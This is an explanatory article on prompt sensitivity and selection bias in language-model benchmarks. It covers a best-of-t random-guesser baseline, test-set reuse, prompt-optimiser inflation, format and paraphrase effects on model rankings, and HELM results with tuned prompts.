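A reader who knows how many prompts a researcher tried can work out how high the best score would be if the model had no skill. Yauney and Mimno proposed using this score as a standard baseline. Researchers usually compare a model with the average score of random guessing, which is 50% on yes/no questions. Yauney and Mimno argue that someone who reports the best score from t prompts should compare it with the best score from t random guessers.

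### The average score of the best guesser

Suppose t guessers each answer n questions at random. Each guess is right with probability p, which is 1 divided by the number of options. The average score of the best guesser follows in five steps:

1. The chance that one guesser gets exactly k answers right comes from the binomial distribution: f(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of n.
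2. Adding up f(0), f(1) and so on to f(k) gives F(k), the chance that one guesser gets at most k right.
3. The best guesser gets at most k right only if all t guessers do. They guess independently, so the chance of this is F(k)ᵗ.
4. The chance that the best guesser gets exactly k right is therefore F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ.
5. Multiplying each k by its chance, adding up the results and dividing by n gives the average accuracy:

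E[best accuracy] = (1/n) · Σ k · [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ]

With two guessers and four yes/no questions, the numbers are small enough to check by hand:

| Right answers, k | One guesser gets at most k | Both get at most k | The better one gets exactly k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 31.3% | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| 2 | 68.8% | 47.3% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 87.9% | 40.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 12.1% |

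The better of the two gets 2.55 answers right on average, or 64%, although each of them averages 50%.

With 100 yes/no questions and ten random guessers, the best guesser scores 57.5% on average. With 1,000 questions, Yauney and Mimno report that it takes more than 10,000 guessers to reach that score, and the normal approximation gives roughly half a million. With only one guesser (t = 1), the formula gives the ordinary baseline, p.

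The same distribution gives the chance that the best of t guessers does at least as well as a prompt with k right answers, which is 1 − F(k − 1)ᵗ.

### Two hundred prompts on BIG-bench Lite

Yauney and Mimno tested six language models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, OLMo, Falcon and a related instruction-tuned model for each. To make the test harder, they quantized the models, storing each parameter less precisely, in 4 bits. They used 16 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a small selection from BIG-bench, with at most 200 questions per task.

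They kept the instruction for each task fixed and varied the solved examples in the prompt. For each model and task, they tried up to 200 random choices of one, two or four examples, for 288 runs in all. The best prompt beat ordinary chance in 255 runs. In 56 of those, or 22%, it did not beat the best of an equal number of random guessers. Without quantization, the share was 15.8%.

Five tasks account for 51 of the 56 cases, and task size alone doesn't explain this. Two tasks with 200 questions produced 12 cases each, while a task with only 32 questions produced none, because the models did far better than chance on it.

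One of the five is emoji_movie, which has 100 questions. The model sees a row of emojis and picks the film they describe from five titles, so chance is 20%. By the formula, the best of 200 guessers averages 31.6%. It scores at least 29% in 98% of cases, so a score of 29% from the best of 200 prompts would be unconvincing, even though a single guesser does that well only 2% of the time. With four solved examples, OLMo's best prompt scored well above 20% but below the best-of-200 baseline, as happened in 11 of the 18 runs on this task.

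### Predicting results on held-out questions

If the best validation score is no higher than the best score among many random guessers, a researcher may want to save the test set for a better prompt. To test this rule, Yauney and Mimno randomly split each task 100 times into a validation set with 75% of the questions and a test set with the rest. Each time, they picked the best of 200 prompts on the validation set and predicted whether it would beat ordinary chance on the test set. It did in 73% of cases.

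| | Prediction from the ordinary baseline | Prediction from the best-of-200 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions overall | 82% | 79% |
| Correct when the prompt beat chance on the test | 98% | 79% |
| Correct when it did not | about 36% | about 81% |

The bottom row is calculated from the reported AUROC, which here equals the mean of the two lower rows and is 0.67 for the ordinary baseline and 0.80 for the stronger one. The stronger baseline is much better at catching prompts that will fail, but it also rejects about a fifth of those that would succeed. Which baseline is better depends on whether it is worse to waste a test or to miss a success.

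The stronger baseline's overall advantage largely disappears within single tasks. On the 14 tasks where a comparison is possible, its AUROC was higher on five, lower on six and the same on three. Much of its overall advantage therefore seems to come from separating hard tasks from easy ones. The test outcomes are also noisy, because a 100-question task leaves only 25 questions for the test. With five options per question, a pure guesser scores above 20% on those 25 about 38% of the time.

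### Published results on instructions and templates

Yauney and Mimno also applied the baseline to two published studies that reported how many prompts they tried. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) compared paraphrased instructions, and *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2024) varied the formatting of templates.

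| Published results | Prompts per result | Beat ordinary chance | Also beat the best of t guessers | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, BIG-bench Hard | 10 | 152 of 165 | 147 | 3.3% |
| Paraphrases, BIG-bench Lite | 10 | 116 of 117 | 109 | 6.0% |
| Formats, 53 tasks of 1,000 questions | 320 | 51 of 53 | 46 | 9.8% |

These shares are well below 22%, because the researchers tried few prompts or used many questions, and most of the models did well. The 22% comes from a setting that Yauney and Mimno deliberately made difficult, so it is not an estimate of how many published results are no better than guessing.

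Few papers give enough information for such a check. In a random sample of 20 papers on few-shot prompting from EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing, six used several prompts. Three of those six reported the best score, and only one of these stated how many times the validation set was used.

### What the baseline can miss

The guessers answer independently, but prompts for the same model share many of their errors, which brings the best score closer to the average. On 100 yes/no questions, the best of 200 guessers averages about 64%. If 200 prompts each had a true accuracy of 54%, and their errors had a correlation of 0.6, the best would average about 63%. The model would then look no better than guessing, although it has some skill. Yauney and Mimno mention dependence between classifiers as a difficulty for future work. Until someone solves it, a score below the baseline shows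 that the evidence for skill is weak, not that the model has no skill.

In another respect the baseline is too lenient, because it is the best guesser's average score, which the best guesser beats about half the time. On emoji_movie, the best of 200 guessers would score 32% or more in 47% of attempts. A prompt would have to score 36% before the chance of the best guesser matching it fell below 5%. That chance is more informative than whether the prompt scored above or below the average.

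A model with no skill can also beat random guessers by favouring one answer. If 60 of 100 correct answers are yes, a model that always answers yes scores 60%, while the best of ten random guessers scores 57.5%. Yauney and Mimno prove that an uneven answer key doesn't help a guesser who picks options at random, but it does help a model that favours the more common answer.

The baseline's largest limitation is that it only tests whether a model beats chance. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 70% on yes/no questions. With 100 test questions and independent errors, the best would score about 77%. That result easily passes the 57.5% baseline, but about seven points of it are luck. GPT-3's published 63.5% on the 277 two-choice questions of RTE passes even more easily, since the best random guesser would average that score only in a pool of more than 100,000. Pure guessing therefore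 cannot explain the score, but the calculation does not show how much a search over prompts added to it. On tasks without answer options, such as arithmetic problems, guessing scores close to zero, so almost any result passes.

### Evidence that reusing a test set does little harm

Machine learning researchers have reused popular test sets for years, and there is good evidence that this has inflated scores less than theory allows. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) summarises the theory. If researchers fix k models before seeing any scores on a test set of n questions, the error in the scores is of the order of √(log k / n). If each choice can depend on earlier scores, the bias can reach the order of √(k / n). For 1,000 models and 10,000 questions, ignoring constant factors, the first formula gives 2.6 points and the second gives 32.

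The larger figure requires a deliberate attack. On a yes/no test, someone could submit many random answer sheets, keep those that score above 50% and combine them by majority vote. Each remaining sheet matches the answer key on slightly more than half the questions, so the combined sheet scores high even if the person knows nothing about the subject.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for such inflation by building new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They repeated the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed, and the better ones tended to lose less. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an early neural network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. If tuning on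 the old test images had caused the drop, later models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from.

Recht and colleagues think their new images were slightly harder. When they assembled three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidate images, average accuracy varied by 14 points depending on how readily human labellers had recognised the images. On the easiest set, models scored 2 points higher than on the original. This makes the explanation plausible, but they acknowledge that reuse could still have raised all the scores by a similar amount.

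Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of harder questions because Kaggle normally splits each test set at random into two parts. The public part determines the scores that participants see during the competition, and the private part determines the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. Public and private scores were close in 33 of the 34 competitions that used accuracy, and the remaining one did not split its test set at random. Even among the top 10% of entries, which are the most likely to have benefited from luck, the gap was typically below one point.

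Three of the few outliers had a public or private test set of only 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), however, concludes that participants can easily overfit a public leaderboard. It includes charts of the competitions with the largest average gaps between public and private scores, but such extreme cases can't show how common overfitting is, and a split that is not random can also produce a large gap.

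The effects are small partly because models make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If their errors were independent, they would agree in this way on 62%. These figures imply a correlation of about 0.6, the value used in many of the examples above.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt also show in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) that the possible overfitting shrinks as the number of classes grows. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the amount of overfitting observed on it is a poor guide to how much to expect on yes/no benchmarks.

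### Small language benchmarks and free-form prompts

The reassuring results mostly come from large test sets, where the formula for selection bias also predicts little harm. If 10,000 equally good entries had an accuracy of 70% and a correlation of 0.6, the top score would be 1.1 points too high on a test of 10,000 questions and 11 points too high on a test of 100.

Reuse on that scale has happened. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) recounts that by 2024 the organisers of ARC Prize, a competition to solve abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. The entries differed greatly in ability, so the 11-point figure doesn't apply to the winner, but ImageNet is not a good reason to ignore the risk.

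In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect on images and language. They trained 36,000 models, with 30 random combinations of training settings for each run, and compared choosing the best combination by its score on the test set with choosing it by its score on a validation set. If the two sets are equally large, the average difference in test score between the two choices is the selection bias.

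| Benchmark | Examples available for all splits | Average inflation over eight models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.1 points | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 9,594 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 4,076 | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| RTE | 2,767 | 1.8 | 1.3 to 2.8 |

The inflation on RTE is about 15 times that on CIFAR-10. RTE is the smaller dataset, so its inflation should be larger, though differences in accuracy and in the models also contribute. Fregonara and colleagues tested randomly chosen combinations of training settings, not prompts. They warn that a search guided by earlier scores could overfit more.

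Prompt optimisers carry out that kind of search. Hu and Tang ran loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. After 11 to 20 rounds, the inflation was 13.6 points with 16 selection questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. Under the formula for selection bias, the inflation would halve each time the number of questions quadrupled, to 6.8 and then 3.4 points. The formula fits the result at 64 questions well but overestimates the inflation at 256.

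Hu and Tang also found a possible limit on the inflation from repeated reuse. An instruction that won partly by luck has an inflated score, so a later rewrite needs an even higher score to replace it. Replacements of an earlier winner overstated their gains less than a model with fresh questions predicted, by 5.2 points instead of 9.7 with 16 questions. This may keep the inflation from growing with every round, but it can also keep a better instruction from replacing a lucky one.

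The prompt optimiser GEPA showed the same dependence on size. Hu and Tang ran it with a Qwen model of 4 billion parameters and compared its gains on the validation questions with gains on 600 held-out questions. TREC requires sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for, and Banking77 requires sorting requests from bank customers:

| Task and starting prompt | Validation questions | Gain on validation | Gain on held-out questions |
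|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, simple | 16 | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77, simple | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K, simple | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| TREC, already optimised | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Banking77, already optimised | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| TREC, already optimised | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Banking77, already optimised | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

GEPA reports results on separate test sets, so this inflation does not affect its published scores, but a quoted validation score would be inflated. TREC has 50 classes and Banking77 has 77, so having many classes is evidently not enough to prevent the inflation when there are only 16 questions.

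A small validation set can also reduce the real gain. MIPROv2, an optimiser that chooses from a largely fixed pool of instructions, gained 11.4 points on held-out TREC questions with 256 validation questions and 5.8 with 16. GEPA's real gain did not clearly depend on the number of validation questions, probably because a smaller set left more of the budget for trying new prompts.

On a more ordinary benchmark, the inflation was modest. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues searched for prompts for 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The best score on the evaluation questions was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, but that value gives weight to every prompt on the shortlist, so the difference includes some search gain. They also chose prompts on one part of the questions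 and scored them on the rest, averaging over repeated splits, which gives a cleaner comparison. The best score from choosing and scoring prompts on the same questions was only 0.7 to 0.9 points above this average.

Even a small bias can reverse a conclusion when the real effect is close to zero. In one of the mathematics experiments, a Mistral model scored 16.9% with its default prompt. The best prompt in hindsight scored 17.4%, but prompts chosen on separate questions averaged 16.3%, which is lower than the default.

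Comparisons between models depend on whether researchers tune them all the same way. Fregonara and colleagues compared eight models on each of five benchmarks. When they tuned every model on the test set, only two of the 40 overtook a rival, and the winners stayed the same. When they tuned one model on the test set and its rivals on the validation set, 18 of the 40 overtook at least one rival. Researchers create the same imbalance when they search for a new method's best prompt on the test data but give each older method only one prompt.

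## Testing models on many prompts and what it does to their ranking

Giving every model the same prompt avoids this imbalance, but the shared prompt may suit one model better than another. Mizrahi and colleagues used their paraphrased instructions to measure how much model rankings depend on the shared prompt. They tested 20 models on 39 tasks and collected about 6.5 million scored answers.

For 25 of the tasks, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the official instructions. Ten come from LMentry, a set of simple language exercises such as writing a word without the letter "l", and 15 come from BIG-bench Hard. An annotator read all 5,044 paraphrases and kept those that described the task correctly, which were 90% on LMentry (about 219 per task) and 84% on BIG-bench Hard (about 147 per task). The paper gives averages of 240 and 175 checked paraphrases, but these match the counts before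 the check. For the other 14 tasks, from BIG-bench Lite, the team used 7 to 12 instructions per task that other researchers had written by hand after the models' training.

Sixteen of the models were open and instruction-tuned, with 80 million to 15 billion parameters. They did so poorly on BIG-bench Hard that the team tested only the 11 largest there and added an example of the answer format to every template. The team ran each template on 100 questions per task, or fewer for shorter tasks. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), who reused the data in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, counted 26 to 100 questions per LMentry task.

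### Two measures of agreement between rankings

Suppose three templates rank four models as follows:

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Model B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Model C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Model D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair. If P pairs of models stand in the same order in both rankings and Q pairs stand in the opposite order, then, without ties,

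τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

Four models form six pairs. Templates 1 and 2 order only A and B differently, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Templates 1 and 3 order three pairs the same way and three differently, so τ is 0. Templates 2 and 3 order four of the six pairs differently, so τ is −0.33.

Kendall's W summarises the agreement among any number of rankings. For m templates and n models, let Rᵢ be the sum of model i's ranks and R̄ the mean of these sums. Then

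W = 12 · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

If all templates agree, the sums lie as far apart as possible and W is 1. If the disagreements cancel out, every model has the same sum and W is 0. In the example, the mean sum is 7.5, the squared deviations add up to 19, and W is 228/540, or 0.42. This is a poor result, because three random rankings would reach 0.33 on average. With 150 or more templates, random rankings would give a W close to zero, and W almost equals the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

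### How far the rankings disagreed

Mizrahi and colleagues calculated W for every task and called values of 0.85 or more strong agreement:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median W | Weak agreement | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMentry | 10 | 0.51 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 15 | 0.78 | 0 | 13 | 2 |
| BIG-bench Lite | 14 | 0.74 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Model rankings agreed strongly on only two of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases. Agreement was low on LMentry partly because the team chose the ten tasks on which models had scored lowest. The format example in every BIG-bench Hard template may have helped the rankings there agree, because it removed one way for a template to fail.

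The most quoted examples come from the pair of paraphrases with the lowest tau, out of more than 10,000 pairs for each task. On one BIG-bench Hard task, T0pp, a version of T0, ranked first of the 11 models with one paraphrase and ninth with another. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases had a negative tau, which means that the two rankings disagreed on more pairs of models than they agreed on. Picking the worst pair exaggerates disagreement in the same way that picking the best prompt exaggerates accuracy. W covers all the paraphrases, so it is the better guide to what a researcher with one arbitrary template should expect.

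W reflects both the effect of wording and noise from short tests. At 50% accuracy on 100 questions, with a correlation of 0.6 between the errors of two templates, the noise specific to each template has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points per score. The gap between two models would then vary by about 4.5 points from one template to the next, even if no template suited either model better. Models closer together than that would often change rank order. On the BIG-bench Hard task with the lowest W, 0.63, a statistical test found no significant difference between the paraphrases. Either each paraphrase helped some models and hurt others, or much of the change in ranking on that task was noise.

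Some effects of wording are much too large to be noise, although the examples here are also hand-picked extremes. When Mizrahi and colleagues changed "does not contain the letter" to "does not have the letter", the accuracy of Falcon-7B fell from 81% to 19%. The same change in a nearly identical instruction raised Flan-T5-XXL from 62% to 88%. The published scores on this task fit 26 questions, apparently one for each letter of the alphabet, so Falcon went from 21 correct words to 5. On a rhyming task, replacing a comma with a colon raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 8% to 85%.

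### The average, the maximum and a combined score

Mizrahi and colleagues argued that no single number suits every purpose, and proposed four:

| Measure | Definition | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Average (AvgP) | Mean score over all templates | Presenting a new model |
| Maximum (MaxP) | Highest score with any template | Building one application with a fixed template |
| Saturation (Sat) | 1 − (MaxP − AvgP) | Showing how little a model loses with other templates |
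| Combined score (CPS) | Sat · MaxP | Choosing one model for many applications, such as a general chatbot |

A model's rank can depend on whether it is scored by its best prompt template or by its average across templates. On LMentry's rhyming task, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B tied for first by maximum score, at 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15%. Models built on Meta's LLaMA generally kept up with those built on Google's T5 when each used its best template, but fell behind on average because many templates brought their scores close to zero. For the vast majority of tasks, the top three models under the official instructions differed from the top three by average or by maximum score.

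Finding a better template can lower a model's combined score. This happens whenever the maximum is already more than halfway from the average to 100%. Falcon's saturation on the rhyming task is 1 − (0.74 − 0.17), or 0.43, and its combined score is 0.32. If its best template had reached only 60%, with the same average, its saturation would be 0.57 and its combined score 0.34. Someone choosing a model for a chatbot would learn more from the average and the maximum separately.

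The maximum also includes selection bias, because it is the highest score on the evaluation questions and the paper describes no separate set for scoring the winning template. Mizrahi and colleagues only advise that developers who use the measure should test their chosen template on new samples. If 150 templates were equally good, with 50% accuracy on 100 questions and the same correlation of 0.6, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. With 220 templates and 26 questions, it would be about 17 points too high.

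Those are upper limits, since the templates were clearly not equally good. If their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points, the bias on 100 questions would fall to about 4.5 points, and with a standard deviation of 10 points, to about 2.5. On the rhyming task, where the best template beat the average by nearly 60 points, luck can explain only a small part of the gap. Taking the maximum also skews comparisons between models, because it inflates the score of a model that does about equally well with every template more than the score of one that depends heavily on the wording.

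For four OpenAI models, running every template on every question would have cost too much. The team estimated each model's average by running each question with a randomly chosen template and repeating this 20 times. To estimate the maximum, they tried all the templates on 10 questions, the best 100 on another 10, and the best 10 on the rest. They used the same questions in the last round to choose the best template and to score it. On a task with 26 questions, that round would have only six. If ten templates each had 70% accuracy and independent errors, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one got all six right.

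With these models, the official instructions scored above the estimated average in 72.5% of cases. With davinci, the oldest of them, they scored 21 points above it on average. A score from the official prompt can therefore be well above what an ordinary paraphrase would give, even if nobody tuned the prompt for the model being tested.

Researchers can apparently skip manually checking the paraphrases. When Mizrahi and colleagues put the faulty ones back, the rankings by average, maximum and combined score hardly changed, with an average tau of at least 0.95 between the old and new rankings. They left out one LMentry task whose scoring script seems to contain an error.

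### Formats that differ only in punctuation and layout

Paraphrases can differ slightly in meaning, and a model may be right to answer them differently. Sclar and colleagues excluded this possibility by keeping every word and changing only the format. They wrote a small grammar for it:

1. A field consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text.
2. A format joins several fields with a space, a line break or another divider.
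3. A list numbers its items with digits, letters or Roman numerals, in one of several kinds of brackets.
4. A casing rule writes the descriptors in capitals, in lower case or with initial capitals.

Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors and differ only in choices such as capitalization and separators. For example, "Passage: … Answer: …" is equivalent to "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …". Further rules exclude layouts that people are unlikely to write.

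FormatSpread reports the difference in accuracy between the best and worst prompt formats. Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions takes 320,000 answers, so the tool limits the number of answers and uses a method called Thompson sampling to choose which formats to test. Half the answers go to finding the best format and half to finding the worst. To find the best, the tool keeps a probability distribution over each format's possible accuracies. In each round, it draws one value from every distribution, runs the format with the highest draw on a small batch of questions, and updates that format's distribution. Promising formats soon get most of the questions. With 51,200 answers, FormatSpread came within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when the questions were divided evenly among the formats.

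Sclar and colleagues applied it to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. All the prompts contained one or five solved examples, so the results are few-shot. The abstract gives differences of up to 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, but the largest spread in the paper is 87.6 points, for LLaMA-2-70B with 320 formats. The median spread was 17.1 points for that model and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, whose maximum was 56.2.

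Chance accounts for some of the spread between the best and worst formats. If 320 formats were equally good, with 70% accuracy on 1,000 questions and a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, the best and worst scores would still be about 5 points apart. GPT-3.5's median spread is not much larger than that, so the format may have mattered little on a typical task. The median for LLaMA-2-70B is more than three times as large.

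A single change to a prompt's format can greatly change a model's accuracy. On a task of sorting passages into four kinds of stereotype, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Since guessing gives 25% with four options, the format with colons must have pushed the model towards wrong answers. These scores came from comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. When the text that the model wrote was checked instead, the format with colons did better, at 61.2% against 33.2%.

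Comparisons between models were less fragile than these examples suggest. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one format, the other led by at least 2 points with another format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, which is firmer evidence that formats can favour particular models than the rankings on 100 questions.

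#### Do good formats carry over to other models?

Testing every model with the same format would at least be fair if the same formats were good for every model. Sclar and colleagues found that the better of two formats for one model was also better for another 56% to 61% of the time, depending on the models, where chance would give 50%. Noise lowers this figure because many formats differ so little that their order is mostly luck, but large differences between formats also often failed to hold for another model.

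They also could not find good formats by improving a format step by step. They changed one detail of a format and then another, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of cases, the rate expected if the three scores were in random order. The accuracy of one format is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of similar formats, so a search has to sample widely.

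In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) compared the templates that worked best for different models. They tested 21 models on four classification datasets, with templates that combined different labels, phrases and separators. They listed each model's ten best templates out of 30, then scored each pair of models by dividing the number of templates on both lists by the number on at least one. Two random lists would share about three templates and score about 0.2. A score above 0.5 requires at least seven shared templates, and only a few pairs of models scored that high on any dataset. Even models of the same family, with the same design and training data, often did best with different templates.

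Voronov and colleagues also tested whether published improvements to few-shot prompting still help when the template changes. Some of these methods correct the model's answer probabilities, and others choose the solved examples more carefully. Each method's inventors had tested it on their own templates. Across ten random templates per method, the corrections usually helped, although a plain prompt with a good template often did just as well. The two methods for choosing examples often did worse than picking examples at random. Voronov and colleagues acknowledge that their random templates may not include the ones the inventors used, so the original results could be correct but depend on a favourable template.

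### Combining templates in one answer

The remedy that Voronov and colleagues propose changes how the model answers. A template ensemble runs each question through several templates, averages the probabilities of each answer and picks the highest. They found that four or five templates were usually enough. These are the results on SST-2, the set of film reviews, with two solved examples in the prompt. Brackets show standard deviations over repeated runs:

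| Model | One template | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 65% (17) | 74% (7) |
| Falcon 7B | 77% (16) | 81% (0) |
| Falcon 40B | 79% (17) | 93% (1) |
| Llama 2 13B | 79% (17) | 85% (9) |
| Llama 2 70B | 83% (14) | 95% (1) |

The ensemble makes accuracy higher and more stable. Averaging the five templates' scores would only have given a steadier estimate of 83% for the largest Llama model, whereas averaging their answers gives more weight on each question to the templates that make the model more confident. Choosing the templates requires no labels, so an ensemble can keep part of the gain from good templates without selection bias. But it takes five times as many model calls, and its score measures a procedure that few users follow, since they usually type a single request.

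### Estimating the whole distribution of scores

The median reported for T0 and the average used by Mizrahi and colleagues each reduce many scores to one. Maia Polo and colleagues instead wanted to report the full distribution of scores over a pool of templates. They read the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get.

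The obstacle is cost. A BIG-bench Hard task with 174 templates and 100 questions requires 17,400 answers. With a budget of 200, each template gets about one question, so its raw score is either 0% or 100%. Their method, PromptEval, fills in the missing answers with a statistical model from educational testing, where not every pupil answers every question:

1. Choose which pairs of template and question to run, so that each template and each question comes up about equally often.
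2. Give each template i a quality θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ, and assume that the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)).
3. Find the values of θ and β that make the observed answers most probable.
4. Estimate each template's score by combining its observed answers with the predicted chances for the other questions.
5. Sort the estimated scores and read off the percentiles.

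A template with quality 1 has a 73% chance of producing a correct answer on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The method can therefore distinguish a good template from one that scored well because it was tested on easy questions. More elaborate versions predict a template's quality from its text, so that results for one template improve the estimates for similar ones.

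With 200 answers, about 1.2% of the full number on BIG-bench Hard, the better versions of the method estimated the median score accurately, but they needed more answers to estimate the extremes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, Maia Polo and colleagues report accurate percentiles over 100 templates using only as many answers as it takes to test two templates in full. The method assumes that a good template helps on every question. If a template helps on some questions and hurts on others, predictions for untested pairs of templates and questions will be less reliable.

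The 95th percentile should not serve as the score of a chosen prompt, because it includes each template's luck on the questions at hand. PromptEval solves a different problem, estimating how scores are distributed across prompts. Zhang and colleagues tried using it to score the winner of a prompt search on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro. With 5% of the prompt-question pairs observed, its estimates were more than 8 points too low. With most pairs observed, they approached the inflated score of the best prompt in hindsight. Zhang and colleagues' repeated splits, which score the winner on held-out questions, gave estimates within 0.1 points of the reference value.

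#### Stable totals on MMLU

Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with all 100 templates. Scores averaged over the subjects changed little from template to template, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within a single subject, scores with the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart, and the best template differed from model to model.

Much of that 10-point spread could be noise. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, or roughly 245 per subject. If all 100 templates were equally good, with 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6 between templates in which questions are answered correctly, the best and worst would differ by about 9 points on one subject and about 1 point on the whole test. Formats that differ only in punctuation may be more highly correlated, in which case noise would explain less of the spread. Still, wording seems to have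 mattered much less on MMLU than on LMentry, and ranking models on all of MMLU is more reliable than ranking them on one subject.

The judge's prompt can also affect a ranking. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge is a language model that rates other models' replies. When Maia Polo and colleagues gave it 100 different prompts, 36% of them changed the order of four similar models.

### Giving each model a tuned prompt on HELM

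HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University with public leaderboards. It usually tests all models with one fixed prompt per benchmark. In *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) asked how HELM's results would change if each model received a better prompt. They connected HELM to DSPy, a programming framework in which an optimiser can fill in a prompt's instructions and solved examples.

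They tested four models on seven benchmarks, three general and four medical, with five kinds of prompt. One was HELM's own prompt, and another put the same instruction into DSPy's layout. The third also asked the model to write out its reasoning before the answer. Two optimisers produced the rest. One searched for good solved examples, and the other, MIPROv2, searched for examples and instructions together. These are the average scores, leaving out two of the five:

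| Model | HELM's prompt | With a request for reasoning | MIPROv2's prompt | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 Mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.3% | 65.9% |

The overall order of the models is the same in every column. On three of the seven benchmarks, however, two models changed places when Aali and colleagues compared their best scores:

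| Benchmark | Models | With HELM's prompt | With each model's best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 84.0%, 81.1% | 84.2%, 90.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1%, 76.3% | 78.4%, 80.6% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0%, 21.0% | 34.7%, 35.3% |

In a revised version of the paper with six models, the models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks, and the average gain was 6%, up from 4% in the first version. The ranking by overall average again stayed the same.

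The optimisers used only training and validation questions, so MIPROv2's scores are free of selection bias. The best-of-five scores are biased upward because Aali and colleagues took the highest of five test scores for each model. With 1,000 questions and only five candidates, this bias adds at most one point. That is too little to explain GPT-4o's new lead on GSM8K, but it could account for Claude's 0.6-point lead on MedCalc-Bench. The disappearance of a 13-point gap on MedCalc-Bench is still a solid result. Claude's lead on MMLU-Pro does not depend on choosing prompts by their test scores, since it was 4.5 points with MIPROv2's prompts.

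Nearly all of the improvement came from letting the models reason, and tuning a prompt for each model contributed very little to these changes. MIPROv2's prompts raised the overall score by an average of 0.1 points compared with giving every model the same plain request for reasoning, and they lowered it for two of the four models. o3 Mini reasons before answering whatever the prompt, so it had the least to gain, and HELM's fixed prompt had given it an advantage over the other three. A better fixed prompt would have removed most of that advantage without any labels. The optimised prompts are also no longer zero-shot, since they contain up to three solved examples.

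### One prompt, the average or each model's best

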